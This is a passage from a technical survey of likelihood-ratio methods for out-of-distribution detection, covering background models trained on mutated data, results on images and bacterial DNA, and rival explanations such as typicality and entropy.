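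The generative model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts each letter from the ones before it. Its likelihood reached an AUROC of only 62.6% on new genera. Ren and colleagues found that its log-likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Related bacteria tend to have similar values, but a new genus can easily have the same GC-content as a known one.

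Even a property as crude as letter frequency can dominate a DNA fragment's likelihood. Suppose 70% of the letters are G or C, with G and C equally common, and A and T equally common. A model that has learned only these frequencies needs an average of 1.88 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits when all four letters are equally common. Over 250 letters, the skewed composition saves about 30 bits, while a ten-letter pattern that the model predicts perfectly saves at most 20.

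GC-content can also mislead general language models. In an example from *GenomeQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about DNA, a model labels a viral sequence as bacterial because its GC-content is high. In images, the corresponding property is the number of black pixels. Ren and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and measured a correlation of 0.85 between log-likelihood and the proportion of black (zero-valued) pixels. Handwritten digits have more black pixels than clothes do, so the model gives them a higher likelihood.

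Plain likelihood can still work for DNA that differs greatly from the training data. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a model trained on the mixed DNA in wastewater. The model's average loss per token, a length-adjusted negative log-likelihood, clearly separated wastewater fragments from human, mouse and random sequences. New bacterial genera are much closer to the known ones, and the background matters more when detecting them.

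### Cancelling the background

Ren and colleagues assume that every input has two components. The background component follows general statistics such as GC-content or the number of black pixels. The semantic component contains the patterns specific to the training data, such as the shape of a shirt or a short DNA sequence typical of one genus. Each position $d$ belongs to one of the two, although nobody observes which. Writing $x_B$ for the background positions and $x_S$ for the semantic ones, and assuming that they are independent, gives

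$$p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

A detector should use only $p(x_S)$, but separating the positions is difficult. The method avoids this by training a second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, to capture the background alone. The log-ratio is the main model's log-likelihood minus the background model's. With $p_\theta$ for the main model, it splits into a background difference and a semantic difference:

$$\text{LLR}(x)=\big[\log p_\theta(x_B)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\big]+\big[\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)\big]$$

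If both models give the background the same probability, the first bracket is zero and only the second remains:

$$\text{LLR}(x)\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

A high ratio means the main model predicts the semantic part much better than the background model does, so the input looks familiar. The detector flags inputs with a low ratio. The score is $s(x)=-\text{LLR}(x)$, which keeps the convention that a higher score means a more unusual input.

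The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The background and semantic parts are independent.
2. Both models fit the background equally well.
3. The main model is sharper on the semantic part, meaning that it concentrates more of its probability on the patterns in the training data.

The third assumption makes the remaining term useful. Probabilities must sum to one, so a model that gives familiar patterns more probability has less left for unfamiliar ones. The main model should therefore assign higher probability than the background model to inputs from a known genus, but not to inputs from a new one.

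An autoregressive model can do without the first assumption. Its log-likelihood is already a sum with one term per position, and anyone can sort those terms into two groups without assuming independence. If the background terms have the same total under both models, what remains is

$$\text{LLR}(x)\approx\sum_{d:\,x_d\in x_S}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}$$

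The cancellation still holds even if the terms at semantic positions depend on earlier background letters, so it relies mainly on the second assumption.

### A ten-symbol example

Consider two inputs of ten symbols each. Both models give every background symbol a log-probability of −0.2, but they differ on the semantic symbols:

| Input | Background symbols | Semantic symbols | Main model | Background model | Log-ratio |
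|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6 at −0.2 | 4, each −2 (main) and −3 | −9.2 | −13.2 | +4.0 |
| OOD | 9 at −0.2 | 1, at −4 (main) and −3.9 | −5.8 | −5.7 | −0.1 |

The main model gives the OOD input a log-likelihood of −5.8 and the familiar input −9.2, which makes the OOD input about 30 times as probable. The OOD input scores higher because nine of its symbols are easy background symbols, even though the main model predicts its one semantic symbol poorly. A detector based on likelihood alone would rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

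The ratio ranks the two inputs correctly. The background symbols contribute −1.2 to the familiar input under both models and −1.8 to the OOD input under both, so they cancel in the subtraction. Each semantic symbol in the familiar input contributes +1, and the only one in the OOD input contributes −0.1.

The example also shows that the ratio grows with the number of semantic symbols. A familiar input with nine background symbols and only one semantic symbol would score +1, much closer to the OOD input's score than to the other familiar input's.

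### The algorithm

The background model learns from a damaged copy of the training data:

1. Train a generative model on the in-distribution data. This is the main model.
2. Copy the training inputs and mutate them. Select each position independently with probability $\mu$, and replace the letter or pixel value there with a random one.
3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the mutated copy. Optionally add weight decay, a penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ on the squared size of the network's weights.
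4. For a new input, compute the log-likelihood under both models and subtract the second from the first. Flag the input if the result is low.

Computing two likelihoods takes about twice as long as computing one. The detector never mutates the inputs it is scoring.

Mutation should destroy the semantic part of an input and leave the background mostly intact. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the intuition that irrelevant noise harms the background less than the semantic part. In DNA, for example, replacing a random fifth of the letters with uniform draws from all four changes about 15% of them. A ten-letter pattern then survives intact only about one time in five, while the average GC-content of a fragment that starts at 70% falls only to 66%.

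The two calculations describe the same mutation rate, $\mu=0.2$, because a random draw sometimes returns the original letter. The paper's main text describes replacing a selected character with one of the *other* characters, but its Algorithm 1 draws from the whole alphabet. With four letters, that draw leaves a selected letter unchanged one time in four, so a rate of 0.2 changes only about 15% of letters. With 256 pixel values, the difference is negligible.

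Later descriptions differ in the same way. Ren and Lakshminarayanan's (2019) blog post about the method, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, draws replacements from all four letters. *Likelihood Ratio Outlier Detection on Genomic Sequences*, a worked example for the open-source library Alibi Detect, always swaps in a different letter. Matching Algorithm 1 at $\mu=0.2$ with the second procedure requires a rate of 0.15.

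Like mutation, weight decay keeps the second model from memorising specific patterns. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adding noise to the inputs is equivalent to weight decay under some conditions.

The second assumption can hold only approximately, because a background model has to allow for mutations in the background too. The error is small for the DNA fragment with 70% GC-content. If only composition matters, the probability of a G is 0.35 in the original data and 0.33 in the mutated data, and the differences for the four letters nearly cancel over a whole fragment. The error can be larger for black pixels in the empty border of a clothing image. The main model can predict such a pixel almost with certainty, but a second model that perfectly fitted images with a mutation rate of 0.3 would give it a probability of only about 0.70, so each one would add about 0.36 to the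 log-ratio. How well the background cancels in practice depends on what the two networks have learned, so the derivation still needs to be tested.

A bad choice of $\mu$ and $\lambda$ can undo most of the gain. Ren and colleagues chose them using validation outliers from a different source than the test outliers. For clothing images, they used NotMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces, and selected $\mu=0.3$ and $\lambda=100$ in most runs. They selected $\mu=0.1$ for CIFAR-10, and $\mu=0.1$ with $\lambda=10^{-4}$ for DNA.

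A designer without validation outliers can simulate some by lightly mutating held-out in-distribution data. On Fashion-MNIST, tuning on simulated outliers with a 2% mutation rate selected $\mu=0.1$ and gave a test AUROC of 95.8%. For DNA, Ren and colleagues used a 10% rate because bacterial sequences are an estimated 96.4% similar on average within a genus and 90.1% within a family. Tuning on these simulated outliers selected the same settings as tuning on the real validation outliers.

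### The genomics benchmark

Ren and colleagues also built a dataset that imitates how new bacteria reach a deployed classifier. They downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes in September 2018, used the genus as the class label, and split the genera by the year of their first recorded discovery:

| Group | Genera | First discovered | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 10 | Before 2011 | Training, validation and test |
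| Validation outliers | 60 | 2011 to 2015 | Choosing $\mu$ and $\lambda$ |
| Test outliers | 60 | 2016 or later | Final test only |

The ten known genera include *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. Their test fragments come from genomes released from 2016 onwards, so no genome appears in both training and test data. The known and new genera are interspersed in the bacterial family tree, so the task is near-OOD detection. A random split of genera could also keep the classes apart, but it would not reproduce the order in which a real system encounters the genera.

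Each genome is cut into fragments of 250 letters, and the paper describes a random sample of 100,000 fragments per class for each split. TensorFlow's copy has only 10,000 per class in the validation and test sets. In both versions, about 86% of the test fragments are OOD. Ren and colleagues tested on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD fragments, so precision or AUPR computed on the full test set is not comparable with their figures.

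### Results on images and DNA

For images, both models in the ratio were PixelCNN++ networks. For DNA, both were LSTMs with 2,000 hidden units, and the main model predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time. The baselines used ordinary convolutional classifiers, apart from WAIC, which combines the likelihoods of several generative models and penalises disagreement between them. These are the average AUROCs:

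| Detector | Fashion-MNIST, digits as OOD | CIFAR-10, SVHN as OOD | DNA, new genera as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8.9% | 9.5% | 62.6% |
| Likelihood ratio, mutation only | 97.3% | 93.1% | 73.2% |
| Likelihood ratio, mutation and weight decay | 99.4% | 93.0% | 75.5% |
| MSP | 73.4% | 91.0% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 94.2% | 72.8% | 52.5% |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 85.7% | 94.6% | 69.5% |
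| Classifier trained to be unsure on mutated inputs | 90.4% | 80.9% | 66.9% |
| Binary classifier, original or mutated | 45.5% | 50.8% | 63.5% |
| WAIC, 5 models | 22.1% | 14.6% | 62.8% |

The likelihood-ratio figures are means of ten runs. The paper's text also reports a rise from 9.1% to 99.6% on Fashion-MNIST, but the 99.6% comes from a single run, so 8.9% and 99.4% are the better figures to quote. The input format also mattered, as rescaling the pixel values to between −1 and 1 gave 93.6% on Fashion-MNIST.

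On CIFAR-10, the likelihood ratio corrected the reversal but did not beat the best classifiers. The ensemble of 20 classifiers scored 1.5 points higher, a gap smaller than the 3.2-point standard error the paper gives for the ratio. The ratio remains attractive for unlabelled data because, unlike the ensemble, it doesn't need class labels.

Ren and colleagues excluded methods that train on real outliers, so the table offers little evidence of how the ratio compares with outlier exposure. The closest baseline is the classifier trained to give uncertain predictions on mutated inputs, which applies the outlier exposure loss to noisy copies of the training data. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than MSP with no outliers, which is consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' earlier finding that noisy training images make poor auxiliary outliers.

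The binary classifier did even worse on images, although it was also trained on original and mutated data. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned features that reveal mutations but are of little use for detecting other outliers. The two generative models have to predict every pixel, so they cannot specialize in detecting mutations in the same way.

### What the heat maps show

The log-likelihood and the log-ratio are both sums over positions, so each position's contribution can be shown separately. Ren and colleagues drew heat maps of both scores for 16 randomly chosen clothing images and 16 digits, with each pixel's brightness showing its contribution.

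In the likelihood maps, the empty area around the object contributes most of the score, but in the ratio maps the object stands out. This matches the explanation that digits get a high likelihood because they have so much empty space. Over the whole test, the ratios for digits cluster around zero, while those for clothes are mostly positive.

The clothing images with the highest likelihood are mostly of sandals, which leave much of the image black. Those with the highest likelihood ratio show typical shirts and bags, and those with the lowest show rare designs, such as striped dresses and sandals with high straps. A detector based on the ratio would flag these rare designs first, even though they belong to known classes.

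The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. Ren and colleagues chose to map the photographs with the highest likelihood, so the examples show that background pixels inflate some scores but not how common this is. The maps are also harder to read than those for Fashion-MNIST, because photographs lack the clear division between a black border and an object.

### How good the detector is on DNA

On the genomics benchmark, the ratio raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, the highest of all the methods tested. FPR80 fell from 66.1% to 47.4%, but the method still misclassified nearly half of the negative inputs at that threshold, and Ren and Lakshminarayanan state that it is not accurate enough for deployment.

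Ren and colleagues report that the ratio is roughly independent of GC-content. Alibi Detect's documentation more cautiously describes the effect as "partially reduced". Its example uses a mutation rate of 0.2 and no weight decay, so the two detectors differ slightly.

The average hides large differences between genera. Ren and colleagues compared each new genus with its nearest known one, using a genetic distance based on how often short sequences of letters occur. The AUROC of the ratio rose with this distance, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.28 for the ensemble of 20 classifiers. Some examples:

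| New genus | Distance to nearest known genus | Likelihood ratio | Ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moorea* | 0.293 | 90.4% | 81.9% |
| *Gemmata* | 0.260 | 86.4% | 61.5% |
| *Dietzia* | 0.147 | 79.6% | 30.6% |
| *Tatumella* | 0.141 | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| *Lelliottia* | 0.095 | 53.5% | 86.6% |

The ratio is better for most genera, but on *Lelliottia*, one of the closest to the known genera, it barely beats guessing while the ensemble does well. A close relative shares many of the patterns the main model learned, so the main model still assigns it a higher likelihood than the background model does. Because the two detectors fail on different bacteria, a laboratory worried about a particular group should check that group's score before choosing between them.

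Anyone who starts from Alibi Detect's code should also check the threshold, which the example sets incorrectly. The example sets it using 1,000 fragments, of which 30% are OOD. The function expects the percentage of fragments to treat as normal, which is 70, but the code passes 30. On a balanced test sample, the resulting detector catches 91.9% of OOD fragments with a precision of 59.5%, so it also flags about 63% of the in-distribution ones. The mistake does not affect the likelihood ratio itself.

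### Later scores on the benchmark

A pretrained classifier has since outperformed the likelihood ratio, but by less than a widely quoted comparison suggests. Fort and colleagues trained a transformer to fill in masked letters of DNA, then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known genera. With Mahalanobis distance as the score, it reached an AUROC of 77.5%. They give 66% as the previous best result, but that is the score of a convolutional classifier with MSP. The likelihood ratio had already reached 75.5%, so the improvement is two percentage points.

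Even those two points depend on when training stops. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 77.5% was a peak early in fine-tuning, when the classifier's test accuracy was only 84.0%. By the end of training, the AUROC had dropped to 55.9%. To stop at the peak, a designer would need validation outliers to find it and would have to accept a less accurate classifier.

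Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, applies the idea of a background model to a classifier's features. It takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. On the fully fine-tuned transformer it scored 72.0%, the same as MSP. On a convolutional classifier without pretraining it scored 69.0%, compared with 66.5% for MSP and 53.1% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Its score also stayed stable as training continued. Both results are below the original ratio's 75.5%, but the method needs a classifier rather than generative models.

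Training on known outliers helped much more. Fort and colleagues trained a small network on top of the transformer, and adding 1 to 100 labelled fragments from each of the 60 test genera to its training data raised AUROC from 76.7% to 88.5%. As in their image tests, the added outliers came from the test classes, so the gain is weak evidence that this approach would help detect genera still undiscovered when the detector was built.

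## Where likelihood ratios fail and which other background models have been tried

What a likelihood ratio can detect depends on its background model. A background model trained on mutated training data is easy to build, but it needs tuning, and on some data the resulting ratio performs worse than the plain likelihood.

### Tuning the mutated background

Ren and colleagues tuned the background model for clothing images over three mutation rates $\mu$ and three weight-decay coefficients $\lambda$. They used two kinds of validation outlier: NotMNIST letters, and held-out clothing images with 2% of the pixels mutated. The validation AUROCs were:

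| $\lambda$ | Letters, $\mu=0.1$ | Letters, $\mu=0.2$ | Letters, $\mu=0.3$ | Mutated clothes, $\mu=0.1$ | Mutated clothes, $\mu=0.2$ | Mutated clothes, $\mu=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 42.6% | 79.5% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 43.3% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |

Six of the nine settings do worse than guessing on letters. The setting chosen on mutated clothes, $\mu=0.1$ with $\lambda=100$, scores only 41.4% on letters, although it reached 95.8% on the test digits. A detector can therefore rate nearly all digits as unusual and still rate letters as more familiar than clothes. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the background model is easy to tune holds for digits, but a user who expected letters would need different settings and would still miss many of them.

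The likelihood ratio fails when the background model is trained with too little or too much mutation or weight decay. With almost none, the background model learns the same patterns as the main model. The log-ratio is then close to zero for every input, and the small differences that remain between the models carry little information about the input.

With very heavy mutation and weight decay, the background model learns nothing. On DNA it then gives each of the four letters a probability of about 1/4 at every position, so for a fragment of 250 letters

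$$\text{LLR}(x)\approx\log p_\theta(x)+250\log 4$$

The second term is the same for every fragment, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The detector therefore ranks fragments by likelihood alone and is just as dependent on GC-content.

The DNA validation results show both effects. AUROC was 55.1% with $\mu=0.01$ and no weight decay, 70.6% with $\mu=0.2$ and $\lambda=10^{-3}$, and 77.5% at the best setting in between. Thirteen of the 20 settings scored at least 75%, so AUROC is much less sensitive to tuning on DNA than on images. The paper's sentence about these extremes swaps $\mu$ and $\lambda$.

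AUROC on the digits was 93.6% with rescaled pixel values and 99.4% without rescaling. Ren and colleagues suggest that the unscaled version starts from a better initialisation for learning the background, but the difference could also come from training length, since the rescaled models trained for 600,000 steps instead of 50,000.

### Close relatives

On DNA, the likelihood ratio barely beats guessing on *Leclercia* and *Lelliottia*, both close relatives of the known genera. However, distance to the nearest known genus has a correlation of 0.57 with AUROC, so it accounts for only about a third of the variation between genera. For example, *Luteitalea*, at a distance of 0.162, has an AUROC of 83.5%, while *Blautia*, at 0.320, has only 70.8%.

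The ensemble of classifiers does much better than the ratio on *Lelliottia*, *Leclercia*, *Tatumella* and *Plesiomonas*. These four belong to the same order of bacteria as three of the ten known genera, *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*. A classifier has to learn the fine differences between those three. A fragment from a relative may partly match several of them, which splits the classifier's probability and shows that the fragment is unusual. The generative model trains without labels, so it isn't specifically trained to learn those differences. Ren and colleagues suggest that ratios built on class-conditional generative models, which model each class separately, might improve detection further.

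### Image pairs on which the ratio does harm

The original image experiments covered two pairs of datasets, both chosen because plain likelihood fails on them. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested several scores on ten pairs. Their generative model was ResFlow, which, like Glow, is a normalising flow, a model that turns an image into noise through invertible steps. They trained the background model on images with a mutation rate of 0.2 and did not tune this rate for each pair. Seven of the pairs gave these AUROCs:

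| In-distribution | OOD | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Compression-corrected | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6% | 85.1% | 79.4% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 36.3% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6% | 44.6% | 80.0% | 94.9% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 18.3% | 57.4% | 60.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 88.0% | 97.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.9% | 8.7% | 34.1% | 96.9% |
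| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.4% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The last two columns are scores discussed below.

The ratio largely corrected the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But with digits as the in-distribution data and clothes as outliers, it turned an almost perfect detector into one that misranks more than nine in ten pairs of a digit and a clothing image. Kim and Yoon do not explain this drop. A tuned mutation rate might have avoided it, but tuning requires validation outliers, and the results with letters show that tuning on these can lead to the wrong setting. A designer should therefore test both the plain likelihood and the ratio on several kinds of validation outlier.

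### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The relative Mahalanobis distance, which improved on the ordinary one on the DNA benchmark, applies a background model to a classifier's features $z$. It uses a Gaussian for each class $k$, with mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and a single Gaussian for all training data together, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The score is

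$$s(x)=\min_k\big[(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)\big]$$

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −1/2 times such a distance, plus a constant. The score is therefore −2 times a log-likelihood ratio, plus a constant. The ratio has a class model in the numerator and a class-free background model in the denominator.

Suppose a classifier has two features and two equally common classes, with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Both features have a variance of 1 within each class. Over all the data, the first feature has a variance of 10 and the second still has 1. An input at (3, 4) has an ordinary Mahalanobis distance of 16 to its nearest class and a background distance of 0.9 + 16 = 16.9, so its relative distance is 16 − 16.9 = −0.9. An input at (0, 0) has an ordinary distance of 9 and a background distance of 0, so its relative distance is 9. The first input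 is therefore more unusual than the second by ordinary distance but less unusual by relative distance.

The second feature cancels because it varies equally within the classes and over the whole dataset. Cancelling it is useful if the feature only adds noise, but the relative distance will miss an outlier that is unusual in that feature alone.

Li and colleagues found that the benefit of this score on images depends on the network. For separating ImageNet from new ImageNet-like classes, the relative distance helped with ResNets but made a negligible difference or worsened detection with vision transformers. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance on a few well-chosen feature directions did better on every network, but choosing those directions required the test outliers.

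### A compressor as the background model

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, observed that generative models give high likelihoods to simple images. They measure an image's complexity by the length $L(x)$, in bits, of its compressed file. The score is

$$s(x)=-\log_2 p_\theta(x)-L(x)$$

A compressor that stores $x$ in $L(x)$ bits acts like a model that assigns $x$ a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$. The score is therefore a negative log-likelihood ratio with the compressor as the background model, which needs no training.

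Ren and colleagues' PixelCNN++ needed 3.20 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.15 for a house number. Suppose PNG, a common lossless image format, needs 6.0 and 4.5. Subtracting PNG's bits from the model's gives scores of −2.80 for the photograph and −2.35 for the house number, so the house number correctly looks more unusual. The correction works here because PNG needs 1.5 fewer bits per dimension for the house number than for the photograph, while the model needs only 1.05 fewer. If PNG's difference were less than 1.05, the photograph would still look more unusual.

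Two later tests show how fragile this balance is. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied the PNG correction to a newer kind of flow. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the correction raised AUROC from 10.5% to 78.2%, close to Kim and Yoon's 79.4%. For a model trained on faces, it lowered AUROC from 72.8% to 22.4% against CIFAR-10 and from 17.9% to 7.7% against SVHN, where Kim and Yoon's AUROC was 80.0%.

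Both groups used PNG and 32 × 32 images, so the generative model or some detail of the calculation must explain the 72-point gap. One possible cause is a mismatch in units. The two terms are comparable only if both are in bits, and Kim and Yoon do not give the base of their logarithm.

The method also needs a compressor that suits the data. PNG exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and many other kinds of data have no equally good standard compressor.

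### A model of general images

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained the background model on a broad collection of images instead of a mutated copy of the task data. Their paper, *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*, argues that convolutional generative models learn much the same low-level features from any set of natural images, such as the smoothness of neighbouring pixels. These features dominate the likelihood, so two models with the same architecture should largely agree on them. The score is

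$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{general}}(x)-\log p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

For the CIFAR-10 task, the general images came from 80 Million Tiny Images. The main model is specialised for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so it should assign higher likelihood than the general model to images of those classes and lower likelihood to images of other objects. Schirrmeister and colleagues report that the ratio detects unfamiliar objects better than the likelihood alone. They improved detection further by training the main model with an added loss that treats the general images as outliers.

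This background model has a practical advantage over mutation because it is trained on a general collection of real images with intact backgrounds, whereas mutated images contain artificial noise that no real input has. But it requires a suitable collection, which raises all the difficulties of choosing auxiliary outliers. Bomatter and colleagues object to likelihood ratios in general because the background model needs OOD data. The objection applies to this version but not to Ren and colleagues' method, which mutates the training data.

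Schirrmeister and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't require a general image collection. Glow, the flow model used in the first reports of the reversal, processes an image at several scales, and the early scales mainly capture low-level features. The method uses only the last scale's contribution to the likelihood, which removes much of the background without a second model.

### A model refitted to each input

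Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) refit the generative model to the input being tested and measure how much its likelihood improves. They call the score likelihood regret, in a paper of the same name:

$$s(x)=\log p_{\theta'(x)}(x)-\log p_\theta(x)$$

Here $\theta'(x)$ is the model's parameters after a few optimisation steps on $x$ alone. Training has already fitted the model to familiar inputs, so refitting should gain little on them. An unfamiliar input leaves more room for improvement, so its regret is higher.

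The refitting must be limited, because if it could raise the probability of every discrete input to 1, the first term would always be zero and the score would again be the plain negative log-likelihood. Xiao and colleagues developed the method for variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses the image into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the image from that code. They refit only the encoder and keep the decoder fixed, so the refitted model can still describe only the kind of images the decoder has learned.

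"Likelihood Regret: An Out-of-Distribution Detection Score for Variational Auto-encoder" reports that several earlier scores work badly on variational autoencoders and that likelihood regret had the best overall results. The method needs neither outliers nor a second trained model, but it runs a separate optimisation for every test input, which makes it slow for a system that receives many inputs.

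### The parent of a fine-tuned language model

Most specialised language models start as a general model that somebody fine-tunes on a narrower set of texts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model Is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the general parent as the background model:

$$s(x)=\log p_{\text{parent}}(x)-\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

The parent model was trained on a vast range of text, probably including much that is OOD for the fine-tuned model, so it should be a more realistic background model than one trained on randomly mutated inputs.

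For example, a model fine-tuned on medical questions might assign a log-likelihood of −45 to a question about drug doses and −40 to a common question about football, while its parent model assigns −60 and −38. By the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone, the football question looks more familiar, because its words are easier to predict. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood from the parent's gives −15 for the medical question and +2 for the football question, so the ratio correctly ranks the football question as less familiar.

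Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its parent on near and far OOD text, spam detection and questions outside a specialised model's field. They report that it was effective in all of these settings. The method often requires no further training because both models already exist. The two models usually divide text into the same tokens, so their likelihoods are directly comparable.

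One likely weakness is that fine-tuning also teaches a model the format of its data. If all the medical questions begin with the same instruction, fine-tuning will also raise the likelihood of a football question that begins with it. A designer can check for this by putting test outliers into the task's format. The ratio also grows with the length of the text, so inputs of very different lengths may need separate thresholds or a ratio per token.

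### Typicality as a rival explanation

All these ratios are based on the assumption that background patterns distort the likelihood. Other explanations of the reversal lead to different expectations about what a ratio can achieve.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) argues that a high density does not make an input typical. For example, the density of a vector of 3,072 independent standard normal values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, is highest at the origin. But the length of a random draw is almost always between 53 and 58, close to $\sqrt{3072}=55.4$, because the region near the origin has almost no volume. A detector based on density would therefore accept the origin as the most in-distribution point.

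Their remedy is to flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction:

$$s(x)=\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P}[\log p_\theta(x')]-\log p_\theta(x)\,\big|$$

One approach compares an input's log-likelihood with the average log-likelihood of in-distribution data. By this measure, house numbers are unusual under a CIFAR-10 model because their likelihood is too high, and detecting them requires no background model.

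Typicality detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 88.7% in Kim and Yoon's test and 79.0% in Bomatter and colleagues'. It fails when the two likelihood distributions overlap, as with CIFAR-10 against faces, where it scored 36.3% and 42.1% in the same two tests. Bomatter and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 contains images with extremely high likelihoods, mostly simple objects on a plain background, and typicality flags these ordinary images first.

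The DNA results favour the background explanation because the ratio improved detection considerably even though the likelihoods of known and new genera largely overlap. Typicality gives no reason to expect that subtracting a second model would help in that case.

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection: typicality depends on which property is measured. The origin has an atypical length, but its values average 0, which is typical. A vector of 3,072 ones has the typical length of 55.4, but its average of 1 is far outside the range of about ±0.05 that random draws produce. The designer of a typicality test has to decide which property matters, much as the designer of a likelihood ratio has to decide what counts as background.

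### Architecture and estimation error

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the reversal to the design of flows. Many flows use coupling layers, which transform one part of the image using the values of the rest. These layers can reach a high likelihood by predicting each pixel from its neighbours, which works equally well on images the flow was not trained on. Changing how the layers divide the image made the flows rely more on its content and improved detection.

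If this explanation is right, a ratio should help when both models rely on the same local correlations, because those cancel. A better architecture could then make the ratio unnecessary.

Coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN++ has none and still shows the reversal. The flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained, which is built on a U-Net (a common image network), also shows it and scored 10.5% on house numbers. The choice of model still clearly matters. Kim and Yoon's ResFlow separated clothes from digits with an AUROC of 88.0% by likelihood alone, while PixelCNN++ scored 8.9% on the same pair. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images slightly and copied them into three colour channels, which may account for some of the difference.

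In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that likelihood is a sound score and that detection fails because of small estimation errors in the trained models. Photographs of animals and vehicles hardly overlap with pictures of house numbers, so an exact model of the photographs should give house numbers almost no probability.

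A very small error in the model is enough to make house numbers more probable than photographs. At 2.15 bits per dimension, PixelCNN++ assigns an average house-number image a probability of about $2^{-6605}$, and at 3.20 bits it assigns an average photograph about $2^{-9830}$. If there are $2^{6000}$ possible house-number images and each has a probability of $2^{-6605}$, their total probability is only $2^{-605}$, so the model would practically never generate one. Each is still far more probable than the average photograph, because the model spreads its probability over many more possible photographs.

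Training will not remove this error, because moving a probability of $2^{-605}$ from house numbers to photographs would reduce the training loss by an amount too small to measure.

If estimation error causes the reversal, a ratio helps only when the background model makes the same errors on the same inputs. Two networks with the same architecture and similar training data probably share many errors, but this isn't guaranteed. Kim and Yoon cite the 2021 paper for a different claim, that the reversal can occur even with a perfect model. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) make that argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*.

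### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal through entropy, the average number of bits that an ideal code needs for inputs from a distribution. Varied, detailed images have high entropy $H$. For in-distribution data $P$ and OOD data $Q$, the difference in average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta]=\text{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)-\text{KL}(P\|p_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

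The KL terms are Kullback-Leibler divergences, the average number of extra bits the model uses compared with the ideal code. A good detector needs the left side to be positive.

The house-number example fits this equation. The house-number images have an entropy of 6,000 bits, and encoding them with the model takes 605 more. If the photographs have an entropy of 9,500 bits and take 330 more, the difference is 605 − 330 + 6,000 − 9,500 = −3,225 bits. The model fits photographs better than house numbers, as it should, but the photographs' higher entropy outweighs the better fit.

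In a likelihood ratio, each entropy appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the entropies cancel. With $p_{\theta_0}$ as the background model, the difference in the average log-ratio is

$$\big[\text{KL}(P\|p_{\theta_0})-\text{KL}(P\|p_\theta)\big]-\big[\text{KL}(Q\|p_{\theta_0})-\text{KL}(Q\|p_\theta)\big]$$

Each bracket is the number of bits saved by using the main model instead of the background model. The ratio works on average if this saving is larger on in-distribution data than on OOD data.

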